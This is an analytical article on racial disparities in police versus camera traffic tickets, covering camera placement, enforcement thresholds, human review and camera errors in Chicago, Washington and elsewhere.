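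Across all four zip codes, about 24% of drivers ticketed by Lafayette officers were Black, compared with about 20% of those ticketed by the vans. That is a relative rate of about 1.3, before any adjustment for location or speed. This rate is far below the 2.0 for Chicago police, measured against camera tickets, and close to the 24 to 33% gap that Aggarwal and colleagues found in Florida.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the Florida and Lafayette figures cover only speeding, where an officer has a radar reading to justify the ticket, while the Chicago figure includes stops for minor faults that officers could find on many cars. If so, most of Chicago's gap comes from stops that a speed camera cannot replace.

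### Western Australia

A February 2019 report by police in Western Australia, released under a freedom of information request, compared fines issued by officers with fines issued by cameras. Cameras issued almost equal numbers of infringements to Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal drivers, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *If I am stopped by police, can I be sure*. When officers pulled drivers over, Aboriginal drivers received 3.2 times more on-the-spot fines than others, according to Government Career's *Racism claimed in WA stats*. For seatbelt offenses, they received 19.2 times more.

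As in Chicago, there is near parity for cameras and a wide gap for police. The Australian Human Rights Commission treats this pattern as evidence of racial profiling. Geoffrey Barnes, the report's author and the police force's director of criminology at the time, called the imbalance "clearly disturbing" but said the figures could not show why it existed.

One reason for that caution is that speed cameras do not record whether drivers are wearing seatbelts, so the 19.2 has no counterpart among speed-camera fines. Another is that the two groups may drive in different places. If Aboriginal drivers spend more time in remote areas with few cameras, equal numbers of camera fines would not mean that the two groups drive alike. A traffic estimate like the one for Chicago could settle that question.

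### Red-light cameras

Researchers have mostly used red-light cameras to find out who breaks the law, and seldom to check the police directly. Quintanar could not obtain a 2002 police study from Montgomery County that used the cameras as a benchmark for stops. Eger and colleagues examined about 7,800 citations from cameras at 18 intersections in one US county, and matched the registered owners' addresses to census data for that county and seven surrounding ones.

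About 30% of the violators were Black, compared with about 15% of the county's population. Eger and colleagues point out that police who stopped violators without regard to race would therefore seem to be targeting Black drivers to anyone who compared their stops with the county's population. Like Levinson's argument about Chicago, their argument assumes that people who run red lights resemble people who commit other traffic offenses.

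Black drivers' relative rate depends heavily on the benchmark. It is about 2.5 measured against the population of the camera county, but many of the violators lived elsewhere. Among violators who lived in the county, about 20% were Black, for a relative rate of about 1.4. Measured against the population of all eight counties, the relative rate is about 1.2.

Eger and colleagues tested whether a neighborhood's racial makeup predicted how many violations its residents committed. Across 2,882 block groups, they found no statistically significant relationship after controlling for income, poverty, household cars and distance from the cameras. If anything, whiter block groups had slightly more violations. An additional car per household was associated with 184% more violations, and block groups farther from the cameras had far fewer.

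The authors had no police tickets from the same area, so they could not say whether officers would have cited a different mix of drivers. They named that comparison as the next step. Their data do show that a household's chance of a camera ticket depends strongly on how close it is to the intersections the county chose for cameras.

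## Does camera placement explain why Black neighborhoods get more tickets?

Ticket rates differ widely between Chicago neighborhoods, although the gap between Black and other drivers on the same road is small. The news organization ProPublica reported in January 2022 that households in the city's majority-Black ZIP codes received about four camera tickets each from 2015 to 2019, compared with more than three in majority-Hispanic ZIP codes and fewer than two in majority-white ones. The reporters counted about 3.1 million tickets to city residents and assigned each one to the ZIP code where the vehicle was registered. Majority-Black ZIP codes had 27% of the households and 38% of the tickets.

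The size of the gap depends on the comparison group. Majority-Black ZIP codes received tickets at more than twice the rate of majority-white ones, but about 1.7 times the rate of all other ZIP codes combined ((38/62) ÷ (27/73)).

ProPublica calculated ticket rates per household because it found no reliable count of drivers or vehicles by ZIP code for those years. Differences in car ownership are unlikely to explain the disparity, though, because Sutton and Tilahun found similar patterns for 2016 to 2019 when they divided by the number of vehicles in each census tract. Speed-camera tickets ranged from 0.07 to 0.94 per household per year across tracts, and most of the tracts with the highest rates were majority-Black.

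Camera placement could produce this gap if the city put more cameras near Black residents, or if it put the cameras near them on roads where each one catches more drivers. If it did neither, the gap must come from differences in how much, where or how fast people drive.

### Who chose the sites

Chicago did not put more speed cameras in Black neighborhoods than elsewhere. Steven Field mapped 160 of them for *Road widths aren't to blame for Chicago's racial disparities in speed cam ticketing* (Streetsblog Chicago, 2022) and found 47 in majority-Black census tracts, 59 in majority-Latino tracts, 51 in majority-white tracts and 3 in majority-Asian tracts. Majority-Black tracts had 29% of the cameras, and about 30% of the city's residents are Black.

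Spreading cameras evenly across neighborhoods could still be unfair if some neighborhoods have more dangerous traffic than others. ProPublica cites a 2017 city report finding that Black Chicagoans die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, so by that measure an even spread might give Black neighborhoods too few cameras. A better test is to compare the places that got cameras with the places that could have had them.

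By law, speed cameras may operate only near schools and parks, but the Illinois General Assembly defined a park broadly, as any land that a park district owns and uses for recreation. It also extended each zone to the far side of the next intersection. The city still had a great deal of choice, since by 2019 it had cameras in only 68 of its nearly 1,500 zones.

Chicago ranks the zones by five types of crashes, listed in the city's *Child Safety Zone Ranking*: all crashes, those involving cyclists or pedestrians, those with serious or fatal injuries, those involving anyone aged 18 or younger, and those in which the reporting officer named speed as a cause. Police judgment therefore plays a small part in where the cameras go.

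In *Determinants of automated speed camera location choice* (2026), Askari, Tilahun and Levinson compared the sites Chicago picked for cameras with eligible sites it passed over. They looked at crash history, the share of children in the nearby population, residents' race and poverty, population density, voter turnout and the makeup of the drivers on each road. They ran their models on every eligible site, then on a sample that matched camera sites with similar sites that had none. They matched sites by propensity score, an estimate of how likely a site was to get a camera given its measured characteristics. A third sample kept only matches with very close scores.

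Crash history and the share of children nearby were the strongest predictors of where cameras were placed. A tract's racial makeup was not a robust predictor. Among areas with similar crash histories and shares of children, poorer areas and densely populated areas were less likely to get a camera.

These results make it hard to argue that Chicago picked camera sites because Black people lived there. The poverty result suggests that the city spared poor areas, which should narrow the ticket gap because Chicago's majority-Black areas tend to be poorer. Askari and colleagues see a drawback, because a dangerous road in a poor neighborhood may end up with neither a camera nor any other protection.

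Favoring sparsely populated areas for cameras may widen the gap in tickets between Black and white neighborhoods. ProPublica reports that Chicago's Black neighborhoods are far less dense than its white ones, and Sutton and Tilahun found that speed cameras in sparsely populated areas issue more tickets per passing car. A preference for these areas would favor sites that produce more tickets, even if nobody at the city considered race or revenue.

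Controlling for crashes does not account for why some neighborhoods have more of them. If the city built faster roads in those neighborhoods and that caused the extra crashes, placing cameras where crashes happen will put cameras there. The siting would not be discriminatory, but the tickets could still reflect an older inequality in how the city built its roads.

Sutton and Tilahun questioned how the city chose camera sites. They could not tell how many years of crashes it considered, or how much weight it gave to crashes involving children or pedestrians. Serious crashes are rare, so a few chance crashes in a short period can push an ordinary street up the ranking. They also urged the city to check that speeding had caused the crashes at a site before installing a speed camera there.

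A Chicago Tribune analysis of crash records since 2004 raises a similar doubt. The 15 cameras with the highest fine totals stood on busy stretches of major roads, according to Wayne State University's *Civil and Environmental Engineering chair weighs in on speed cameras in Chicago*. The records showed that speeders had hit no children there for more than a decade. Children were usually hurt on smaller streets, and the records seldom listed speeding as the cause. This is compatible with the findings of Askari and colleagues, who tested what predicted where cameras were placed, not which cameras issue the most tickets. Ranking sites by the number of crashes, rather than crashes per passing car, will also tend to favor busy roads, which produce more tickets.

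Politics also has some influence on where cameras go. In 2018 the city added cameras at five locations after aldermen and residents asked for them, although staff first measured speeds there, according to Streetsblog Chicago's *CDOT will install speed cams at 5 locations where residents requested them* (2018). Few of the first 16 cameras in the city's 2025 expansion went to the South and West Sides, where most of Chicago's traffic deaths occur. Streetsblog Chicago's *Debate over speed cams proven to save lives continued at Tuesday's committee meeting* (2025) gives pushback from local alders as the likely reason. Several of them had wrongly claimed that the existing cameras were concentrated in those areas. The city planned to spread the next 11 cameras more evenly.

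Askari and colleagues studied Chicago's first speed cameras, most of which the city installed in 2013 and 2014. Their results don't cover the speed cameras added recently or the city's red-light cameras, which it began installing a decade before the speed cameras and which don't have to be near a school or park.

### Freeways and park hours

If the number of cameras doesn't explain the gap, the kind of site might, because ticket rates vary widely between cameras. From 2016 to 2019, Chicago's red-light cameras issued between 0.3 and 79.8 tickets a day per 10,000 passing vehicles, with an average of 5.4. Speed cameras issued between 0.3 and 109, with an average of 11.6. Half of the speed cameras issued fewer than 6.7, so a small number of cameras accounted for much of the total.

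In Sutton and Tilahun's models, the number of tickets per vehicle did not differ significantly between majority-Black areas and majority-white or other areas. Cameras in majority-Hispanic areas issued fewer tickets, and there was weak evidence that speed cameras had a lower ticket rate in majority-white areas than in majority-Black ones.

In that comparison, the red-light model controls for distance from a freeway, road density and nearby violent crime, and the speed-camera model controls for road density, population density and whether the camera is near a school or a park. The comparison therefore shows that cameras on similar roads ticket at similar rates in Black and white areas. But the roads in those areas differ in some respects. The table combines Sutton and Tilahun's figures for 2016–2019 with Streetsblog Chicago's 2022 count of traffic lanes.

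| Feature of the camera sites | Majority-Black areas | Majority-Hispanic areas | Majority-white areas* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway | 21.2% | 7.6% | 10.4% |
| Median distance from red-light camera to freeway | 0.6 miles | 1.7 miles | 0.85 miles |
| Speed cameras in school zones | 33% | 71% | 36% |
| Speed cameras on roads with four or more lanes | 47% | 56% | 65% |

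*In the first three rows, this column also includes areas where no group or another group has a majority.

Freeways matter most for red-light cameras. Cameras within 350 feet of a freeway were 12.8% of the city's red-light cameras but issued 32% of red-light tickets. After Sutton and Tilahun accounted for traffic volume and other features, a red-light camera that close to a freeway issued about 170% more tickets than one farther away. Red-light cameras near freeways are about twice as common in majority-Black areas as in majority-white or other areas.

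The shares above imply that a red-light camera near a freeway issued about 3.2 times as many tickets as one elsewhere. By a rough calculation, the average majority-Black area, with 21.2% of its red-light cameras near freeways, would get about 19% more tickets per camera than an area with 10.4%. This could contribute to the higher ticket rate, but it is far from enough to double it.

Sutton and Tilahun could not tell which kinds of red-light violations drivers were committing at these intersections. Driving straight through a red light is far more dangerous than making a permitted right turn on red without stopping, but both carry a $100 fine. The researchers advised the city to find out which violations were occurring and to set fines according to the potential for harm.

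They also found that four red-light cameras that each covered five lanes issued about twice as many tickets as the others, and three of the four were in majority-Black areas. Red-light cameras also issued more tickets in places with more violent crime. Tilahun suggested to ProPublica that drivers who feel unsafe may hurry through intersections.

For speed cameras, the equivalent feature is operating hours. Park cameras run longer than school cameras, and the average park camera issued about four times as many tickets from 2016 to 2019. But majority-Black areas and majority-white or other areas have nearly the same mix of the two types, so the mix would make a difference of only about 3% in tickets per camera. It helps explain why cameras issue so few tickets in majority-Hispanic areas, where 71% of them are in school zones.

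Households in majority-Hispanic ZIP codes still received considerably more tickets than those in majority-white ones. The cameras near people's homes evidently do not determine how many tickets residents get.

### Two streets

ProPublica compares two speed cameras about 20 miles apart, both on streets with a 30 mph limit. One is on West 127th Street in West Pullman, a majority-Black neighborhood on the Far South Side. The road has four lanes and runs past a fenced steel plant, with a sidewalk on only one side. The site was eligible for a camera because a bike trail crosses the street. Two reporters watched the trail for about half an hour one October morning and saw no cyclists or pedestrians.

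The other camera is on West Montrose Avenue, beside Horner Park in the whiter and wealthier Irving Park neighborhood. The street has two lanes, bright crosswalks and a concrete island that drivers must steer around. The reporters saw more than a dozen people walking or cycling in about the same time.

In 2020 the camera on West 127th Street issued 22,389 tickets for going 11 mph or more over the limit, while the camera on West Montrose Avenue issued five.

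Traffic volume must account for part of the difference, and ProPublica gave no car counts for either street. But a factor of more than 4,000 is far too large for traffic alone to explain. Drivers slow down for narrow lanes, obstacles and people. Jesus Barajas, who studies transportation at the University of California, Davis, told ProPublica that drivers will go 50 mph on a road that feels like a highway.

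The reporters then ranked all the program's park cameras by how often they had ticketed cars for speeding by at least 11 mph between 2015 and 2019, and compared the top ten with the bottom ten. They used only park cameras because those issue most of the tickets. The ten with the most tickets were all on four-lane roads, and six were in majority-Black tracts. Of the ten with the fewest, eight were on two-lane streets and two were in majority-Black tracts. The tracts around the first group had about 6,400 people per square mile, less than half the density around the second.

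Streetsblog Chicago, a transportation news site whose coverage favors speed cameras, objected to the inference that wide roads cause the racial gap. Field counted lanes on Google Street View and found that 47% of the speed cameras in majority-Black tracts were on roads with four or more lanes, compared with 65% in majority-white tracts. If road width alone caused the disparity, the cameras with the most tickets should be in white neighborhoods.

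The objection is valid against the claim that the city put its cameras on wider roads in Black neighborhoods. ProPublica's top and bottom tens include only 20 cameras, and a pattern at the extremes may not hold for the other 140 or so. The authors told Streetsblog that they had not established that cameras in Black tracts were more often on four-lane roads.

But lane counts do not show how fast people drive. People drive more slowly on a four-lane road with shops, buses, crossings and parked cars than on one that runs past a steel plant. Streetsblog conceded that many Black neighborhoods have fewer people on foot and more vacant lots and industrial land, which gives drivers fewer cues to slow down. This fits Sutton and Tilahun's finding that speed cameras issued fewer tickets per car where there were more streets and more residents. Width seems to matter mainly where the surroundings are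 empty. Wide roads are not more common around cameras in Black neighborhoods, but wide roads with empty surroundings may be. Nobody has yet tested that directly.

A ticket at West 127th Street also doesn't necessarily go to someone who lives in West Pullman. The road carries dozens of trucks and commuters, and any camera's tickets go wherever the drivers live. Road design around a camera can explain a neighborhood's tickets only to the extent that the residents drive the road more than other people do.

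### Who drives past the cameras

The neighborhood figures and the per-driver figures for Chicago can be reconciled with a simple identity:

tickets per household = camera passes per household × tickets per pass

Xu and colleagues estimated that Black drivers received about 17% more camera tickets than other drivers on the same roads. Majority-Black ZIP codes received about 70% more tickets per household than all other ZIP codes. If the two figures described the same people, households in majority-Black ZIP codes would have to drive past cameras about 45% more often than households elsewhere (1.7 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 1.45) to account for the rest of the gap, or drive more often past the cameras that issue the most tickets, such as those beside freeways.

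This is a rough estimate because the figures cover different years and many people in majority-Black ZIP codes are not Black. If Xu and colleagues' method understated the Black share of camera tickets, the gap per pass is wider and exposure explains less of the disparity. For example, if Black drivers received 56% of the tickets on a road where half the drivers are Black, instead of 54%, the factor attributed to exposure would fall to about 1.3.

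Sutton and Tilahun had no data on how far or where residents drove, so they estimated exposure using substitutes for each tract, including jobs and children per household, household size, income, trips by residents who drove for ride-hailing companies, and the number of cameras and chain grocery stores within three miles. Tracts with more jobs and more children per household received more red-light and speeding tickets. So did tracts with fewer chain grocery stores nearby, which fits the idea that people without shops close to home drive farther. Lower-income tracts received more red-light tickets, but income made no detectable difference to speeding tickets.

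Tracts with more park cameras within three miles had more speeding tickets. But the number of nearby cameras did not follow the same racial pattern as the tickets, so proximity cannot be the main cause of the racial gap in ticketing.

Majority-Black tracts still received more tickets of both kinds after all these controls. Sutton and Tilahun caution that their substitute measures are crude and that race in the model may reflect travel they could not observe. The remaining gap could also come from faster driving, which their model cannot separate from unobserved travel. However, Cai and colleagues found that speeding barely varied with a police beat's racial makeup, which is some evidence against the faster-driving explanation.

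Other evidence suggests that driving patterns differ. A Chicago Metropolitan Agency for Planning study cited by ProPublica found that Black residents are about as likely as white residents to drive to work but have longer commutes. Alejo Alvarado, a transportation planner, told ProPublica that many low-income Black neighborhoods lack grocery stores, pharmacies and hospitals, so residents must drive for ordinary errands.

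During the pandemic in 2020, the ticket rate for households in majority-Black ZIP codes rose from more than twice the majority-white rate to more than three times. Camera placement cannot explain the rise, because the city had hardly changed its cameras, and it did not lower its ticketing threshold until March 2021. ProPublica attributes the rise to Black and Latino workers being much less likely to have jobs they could do from home. But that explanation does not easily fit the much smaller rise in majority-Hispanic ZIP codes. Drivers may also have sped more on emptier roads, which would have raised the rate for whoever was still driving.

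Some owners who often drive past cameras accumulate tickets quickly. Rodney Perry, whom ProPublica interviewed, left a logistics job in 2021 to start a business that took him past Chicago's cameras more often, and he received 11 camera tickets that year. Of the roughly 1.09 million Chicago vehicles that received a ticket or warning in Sutton and Tilahun's data, 48% received only one in four years and 33% received two or three. The remaining 19% must have received at least 40% of the total. Some of their drivers are probably reckless and others may drive for a living, but the two groups can't be told apart by their ticket counts.

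### Washington, DC

The most widely quoted figure about camera placement comes from Washington. In *Predominately black neighborhoods in D.C. bear the brunt of automated traffic enforcement*, Farrell (2018) compared 2016 moving violations across the city's census tracts by racial makeup. Cameras produced 96% of the 966,806 violations. Tracts at least 80% Black had twice the citywide average of violations per resident, and tracts at least 80% white had about an eighth of that average. Farrell concluded that a driver in a heavily Black area was over 17 times more likely to receive a ticket than a driver in a heavily white one.

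Crashes per resident were similar in all the groups of tracts, so crashes did not seem to justify the difference. But five unusual tracts, four of them at least 80% Black, accounted for much of it, often because of a single camera. Without those five, heavily Black tracts had 29% more violations per resident than the city average, and heavily white tracts remained well below it.

The figure divides the tickets that cameras issued in a neighborhood by the number of people who live there. Many of the ticketed drivers live elsewhere, so it does not measure anyone's chance of getting a ticket. According to the Office of the D.C. Auditor's *Vision Zero Part II* (2024), 80% of the vehicles that received camera tickets had out-of-state registrations. Farrell acknowledged that the data covered neighborhoods, not drivers, and could not show that Black drivers received more tickets. He assumed that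 the number of drivers in a tract was proportional to its miles of traffic lanes, but a mile of freeway lane carries far more cars than a mile of side street.

The caveat has largely dropped out of public debate. The D.C. Policy Center's *Team Trump moves to ban traffic cameras in DC* (2026) quotes a January 2026 New York Post article that presents the figure as the chance that residents of Black neighborhoods will get a ticket. Slate had already raised the problem in a passage quoted in the D.C. Policy Center's *The American Addiction to Speeding* (2021), arguing that Black Washingtonians are more likely to live near fast main roads and that white suburbanites drive on those roads too. Planetizen's *Don't Wokewash the Status Quo* makes the same argument about Buffalo, where the heavily Black East Side lies next to a suburb that is 81% white.

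Evidence from Baltimore supports the critics. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore speed cameras aren't nabbing neighbors, new study says* (2024) describes an analysis of nearly 268,000 citations from 164 cameras in the first half of 2023. Even with two interstate highway cameras excluded, the vast majority went to people who lived outside the camera's neighborhood. These drivers, including commuters with out-of-state plates, may still be Black. The data from both cities show that tickets per resident is a poor measure, but they don't show who receives the tickets.

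One camera can substantially change a neighborhood's ticket total. In fiscal year 2017, Washington's highest-earning camera brought in $16.8 million in fines from Kenilworth Avenue, next to a residential neighborhood. The D.C. Policy Center found that the speed limit there dropped from 50 mph on the freeway to 25 mph on the avenue, and that the signs were confusing. A third of the camera's violations were for driving more than 15 mph over the limit, compared with 14% at the median camera. In the first half of 2024, the top camera was on the Potomac River Freeway near the Kennedy Center, with nearly $5.9 million in tickets, according to Axios (2024). That is one of the city's wealthier areas. Repeating the calculation with newer data would assign those tickets to a different group of neighborhoods, although many of the commuters might be the same people.

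Washington did not always put its cameras at the most dangerous locations. The D.C. Auditor examined 170 red-light and speed cameras and found 104, or 61%, at places with a record of serious crashes. Another 30 were six or more blocks from any such place. Only 8 of the 25 most hazardous intersections had a camera. A third of the cameras the auditors sampled had no completed site assessment. The speed camera on the Anacostia Freeway also lacked one, though it issued $39.7 million in fines over fiscal years 2021 and 2022, more than double the total of any other camera. Transportation officials said that drivers there often exceeded the speed limit by 22 mph or more, but the road was not on the city's map of high-injury streets.

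The Office of the D.C. Auditor also found that when officials decided whether to move a camera, they judged it mainly by how many tickets it issued, not by crashes or speeds. If they tended to leave cameras that issued many tickets in place, tickets would have become concentrated on fast roads over time, regardless of who lived nearby. Officials have since published how they select sites and begun to prioritize high-injury streets.

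Better targeting may not reduce the number of cameras in poor neighborhoods. Rodrigue, who analyzed the city's data for the local site Greater Greater Washington, counted major traffic injuries by ward between August 2022 and August 2024. Wards 7 and 8, which have the lowest average incomes, had 122 and 128, while Ward 3, which has the highest, had 32. The city put all the cameras it added at the end of 2023 in the eastern part of the District. These counts seem to conflict with Farrell's finding that crashes per resident were similar everywhere, but Farrell counted every crash, and a fast road can have an ordinary number of crashes but much worse injuries.

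### Oakland

Oakland's speed camera pilot is a newer test of choosing camera sites by crash record. Bernal, Horiike and Mills (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Equity in Traffic Enforcement*, found that camera placement was strongly associated with crashes, rather than with race, income or age alone. That agrees with the Chicago result, but the report's abstract doesn't describe a comparison with matched sites that the city rejected, like the one Askari and colleagues made.

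In Oakland, speeding-related crashes are highly concentrated along major corridors in East Oakland, and Hispanic communities are more exposed to the effects of speeding than others. Bernal and colleagues also found a very strong relationship between road width and speeding, especially on Hegenberger Road. A city that places cameras where these crashes happen will therefore put them on wide roads in those communities, and residents who use the roads every day will pass the cameras more often than anyone else.

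Moving the cameras elsewhere would cut the tickets but leave the road as dangerous as before. Where sparse surroundings encourage speeding, Sutton and Tilahun recommend slowing traffic with other measures, either instead of cameras or alongside them. Dan Lurie, then policy chief to Chicago's mayor, agreed in an interview with ProPublica that redesigning the streets was the best solution. Rebuilding a four-lane road takes much longer than putting up a camera, and until it happens, drivers are fined for behavior that the road encourages. Planetizen's *DC's Traffic Cameras Are Working, but Not a Panacea* (2024) quotes Rodrigue describing this as punishing drivers "for the sins of traffic engineers."

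## Who decides what the camera counts as a violation?

Although a car is either over the speed limit or not, a city that has chosen a camera site still has to decide how far over the limit a driver may go, when the camera runs and whether a first violation brings a fine. These decisions affect many people. About 42% of the speed-camera tickets Chicago mailed in 2019 were only warnings.

Red-light cameras often allow a "grace period" of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes, according to Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*. At 30 mph a car covers 4 to 9 feet in that time. A city must also decide what to do about drivers who turn right on red without stopping. Chicago fines them as much as drivers who go straight through, but it could send a warning instead.

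A police officer can decide what counts as a violation one car at a time, but Hartzog and colleagues point out that for a camera, someone has to decide in advance.

### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

Hartzog, a law professor, and three academics at the US Military Academy at West Point had already tested how much these details matter. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (Shay, Hartzog and colleagues, 2013), 52 programmers each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets from the same driving record. A Toyota Prius's on-board computer recorded the speeds during an hour-long commute, and the researchers supplied realistic speed limits.

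The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks and worked separately. Some had to implement "the letter of the law", while others received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

For that one commute, the students' programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip, on a route where police stationed at most two cars on any day. Programs by students who had followed the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than an officer would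 have.

The results diverged mainly because speeding laws do not say how to count violations. Legislators wrote them for an officer who measures a car's speed once, whereas a sensor in the car measures it continuously. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second in a 30 mph zone, and the car travels at 33 mph for 40 seconds, 30 mph for 5 seconds and 38 mph for 20 seconds. The number of tickets depends on how the program counts violations.

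| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 30 mph is an offense | 60 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 30 mph is an offense | 2 |
| Every unbroken stretch at least 6 mph over the limit is an offense | 1 |
| Every unbroken stretch at least 10 mph over the limit is an offense | 0 |

The programmers also had to decide whether to tolerate small violations, and whether speeding for longer was a more serious violation. The Prius exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set at the limit, so a program with no tolerance would ticket a driver who was trying to obey the law.

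The experimenters wrote that the code runs without bias but that "bias is encoded into the system". By bias they meant the programmers' judgment, not racial prejudice, and the programs had no information about the driver. A counting rule can still affect groups differently. If every reading over the limit counts as a separate offense, a driver with a long commute will pay more in fines than one with a short commute who speeds just as habitually.

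A fixed camera mostly avoids the counting problem because it measures a car once as it passes. The problem can still arise when a driver passes more than one camera, or a camera and a police officer, on the same trip. Chicago addresses the situation with a police officer by accepting a police ticket for the same speeding as a defense against the camera ticket.

The researchers asked the students afterwards whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one refused, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), and the other student wanted a secret exemption for herself. The researchers warned governments against leaving the coding to outside companies, because someone with the authority to make rules should decide details that look minor. They recommended written specifications, rigorous testing and code that the public can inspect.

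Including a lawyer may not be enough. For *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues asked 15 teams to write software that tells people how part of the US Bankruptcy Code applies to them. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice. Bankruptcy law is much vaguer than a speed limit, so a traffic agency should find the task easier. But the mistakes favored harsher enforcement, as the letter-of-the-law programs did.

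Sometimes an organization wants the machine to depart from the written rule. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of baseball's automated ball-strike system, found a deliberate gap between a clear rule and the way technology enforces it. Chicago's speed cameras had a similar gap until 2021.

### Chicago's threshold

According to Sutton and Tilahun, Chicago's fine for driving 6 to 10 mph over the limit was $35, but the city sent tickets only to owners of cars going at least 10 mph over. In March 2021 it lowered that threshold to 6 mph without changing the fine, and many more owners had to pay it.

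By then the city had seen preliminary findings that majority-Black ZIP codes received the most camera tickets. Sutton and Tilahun had shown them to officials in April 2020, and the city then hired the two to study the issue further. Six months later Mayor Lori Lightfoot, who had campaigned against the city's "addiction" to fines and fees, proposed the lower threshold. The City Council approved it as part of the 2021 budget.

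The mayor's office defended the change as a safety measure. Traffic deaths had reached their highest level in a decade in 2020, and Dan Lurie, the mayor's policy chief, told ProPublica that cameras were one tool for reducing them and that fines could change reckless drivers' behavior. The Active Transportation Alliance, which supports camera enforcement, suspected the city wanted revenue, because the proposal came in a budget. The group also objected that the city would expose more people to tickets without understanding the effect on racial equity.

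The rise in deaths was a good reason to act, but Lurie's argument about reckless drivers doesn't fit the change well. Chicago was already fining owners $100 when a car went 11 mph or more over the limit. The new threshold added only drivers going 6 to 9 mph over, and judging by Lafayette, police officers rarely ticket them. A better argument is that drivers who expect no ticket at 9 mph over will drive at that speed, so a lower threshold might slow everyone down. Testing that would mean comparing speeds at the same cameras before and after March 2021, but the pandemic was also changing traffic then.

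In 2021 the city issued more than 1.4 million tickets for going 6 to 10 mph over the limit, without having to install a camera or hire a police officer. That was more of these tickets than in the previous eight years of the program combined, and they could have brought in about $50 million if every owner had paid on time.

Business owner Rodney Perry received 11 camera tickets that year. Eight were for speeding, including five for going 6 or 7 mph over the limit. Under the old threshold, he would have received six tickets in all for the same driving.

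ProPublica found that racial disparities persisted after the change. The difference in tickets between neighborhoods can grow even when the ratio stays the same. Suppose households in one neighborhood receive two tickets a year and households in another receive one. If a lower threshold doubles the number of tickets everywhere, the ratio is still two to one, but the gap grows from one ticket a year to two. A city that tracked only the ratio would conclude that the new threshold had not affected equity.

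The lower threshold applied to every driver, but when officials chose it, they had evidence about who would bear more of the cost. The same issue arises with AI systems that flag cases above a chosen score, because whoever sets the score also determines how many people the system flags.

### What reviewers can and cannot see

Illinois law requires people to review every event that triggers a camera's sensors. In Chicago, the vendor makes the first decision and the city makes the final one. In 2019, reviewers confirmed 31% of red-light events and 28% of speed events as violations, so they influence the number of tickets far more than the word "automated" suggests.

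The percentages may be low because sensors trigger very easily, leaving reviewers to throw out events that were never violations. Reviewers may also discard many real violations because, for example, they cannot read the license plate. Rejecting false alarms protects drivers, but rejecting real violations is a form of leniency, which could introduce bias if some groups receive more of it than others.

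Reviewers in Illinois do not need to identify the driver, which removes the most obvious route for racial bias. They can still see the car and the street, and could infer something about the owner from either. Sutton and Tilahun, like Xu and colleagues, studied the tickets the city issued, so they could not tell whose violations reviewers rejected. Police records have the same weakness when they leave out speeders whom officers let go.

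Even a small difference in rejection rates could matter. If reviewers confirmed 28% of events involving one group and 33% of events involving another, the second group would receive about 18% more tickets for the same number of events. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap, 17%, between Black and other drivers on the same roads in Chicago. The ticket data contain no evidence that reviewers caused that gap, but they don't rule it out. The city could check by comparing rejection rates across owners' neighborhoods for cars recorded at the same speed by the same camera.

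Some violations go unpenalized for reasons unrelated to a reviewer's judgment. In 2019, the city could not match the plate to an address in about 7% of confirmed speed violations, and owners with out-of-date registration records may avoid penalties this way more often.

Hartzog and colleagues argue that governments should keep people involved when they automate part of enforcement. If cameras watch the road, people should review the recordings, because a program cannot foresee every good reason for breaking a rule, such as rushing a patient to a hospital. The authors accept that automation can make enforcement more consistent and reduce the abuse of discretion. But under their proposal, a reviewer who can excuse the driver with the patient can also excuse drivers for worse reasons. Still, a reviewer who never sees the driver knows less about them than an officer at the car window does.

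A second worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when there are signs that it is wrong. Chicago's reviewers reject about 70% of events, but they may be skeptical about some things and not others. An unreadable plate is easy to spot, while a wrong speed reading may look just like a right one.

### When the camera is wrong

Some motorways in England have electronic signs that change the speed limit according to traffic. A delay between the signs and the cameras meant that some drivers who were obeying the limit were recorded as speeding. If a sign changed from 50 to 60 mph, for example, and the camera registered the change late, a driver at 58 mph would appear to be speeding. The fault went unnoticed for about four years because the records it produced looked normal.

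National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major roads, reported about 2,650 false activations since 2021, or fewer than two a day (*Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly*, 2025). Not all of them led to enforcement, according to Highways Magazine.

The discovery of the fault began when one driver challenged a speeding offense on the M5 motorway, according to a ministerial statement quoted in *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026). National Highways told the government about the fault in September 2025 and had established by mid-October that it was national. The fault affected 154 cameras. In November 2026 the Home Office revoked its approval for that type of camera, which took all 154 out of use, according to *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026).

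Police in 22 areas dropped more than 36,000 speeding cases, according to GB News' *Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts*. That is almost 14 cases for every false activation, so most of these drivers had probably been speeding. Because the evidence was unreliable, police could not easily tell them apart from drivers who had not been speeding.

Other recent errors had different causes. South Australia's police withdrew 8,000 speeding fines, worth 4.7 million Australian dollars, because mobile cameras had not complied with requirements, according to Cedar News' *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines* (2026). A noncompliant camera may still measure speed correctly, so some of those drivers may have been speeding. Colorado Springs had a billing error, according to Blyn's *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software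 update* (2026).

An officer with a badly calibrated radar gun can make the same kind of mistake, but only for the cars they stop. A faulty camera repeats its mistake until someone notices. Few owners in Chicago request a hearing, so a rare error there could last a long time before anyone challenged it.

None of these faults depended on who was driving, but a camera's errors affect only the people who pass it. Ireland's state auditor reported that faults in two fixed cameras had made more than 2,700 speeding offenses invalid (Cunningham, 2026, *C&AG*). Anyone who drove past one of those cameras every day had many more chances to be wrongly fined than someone who lived across town.

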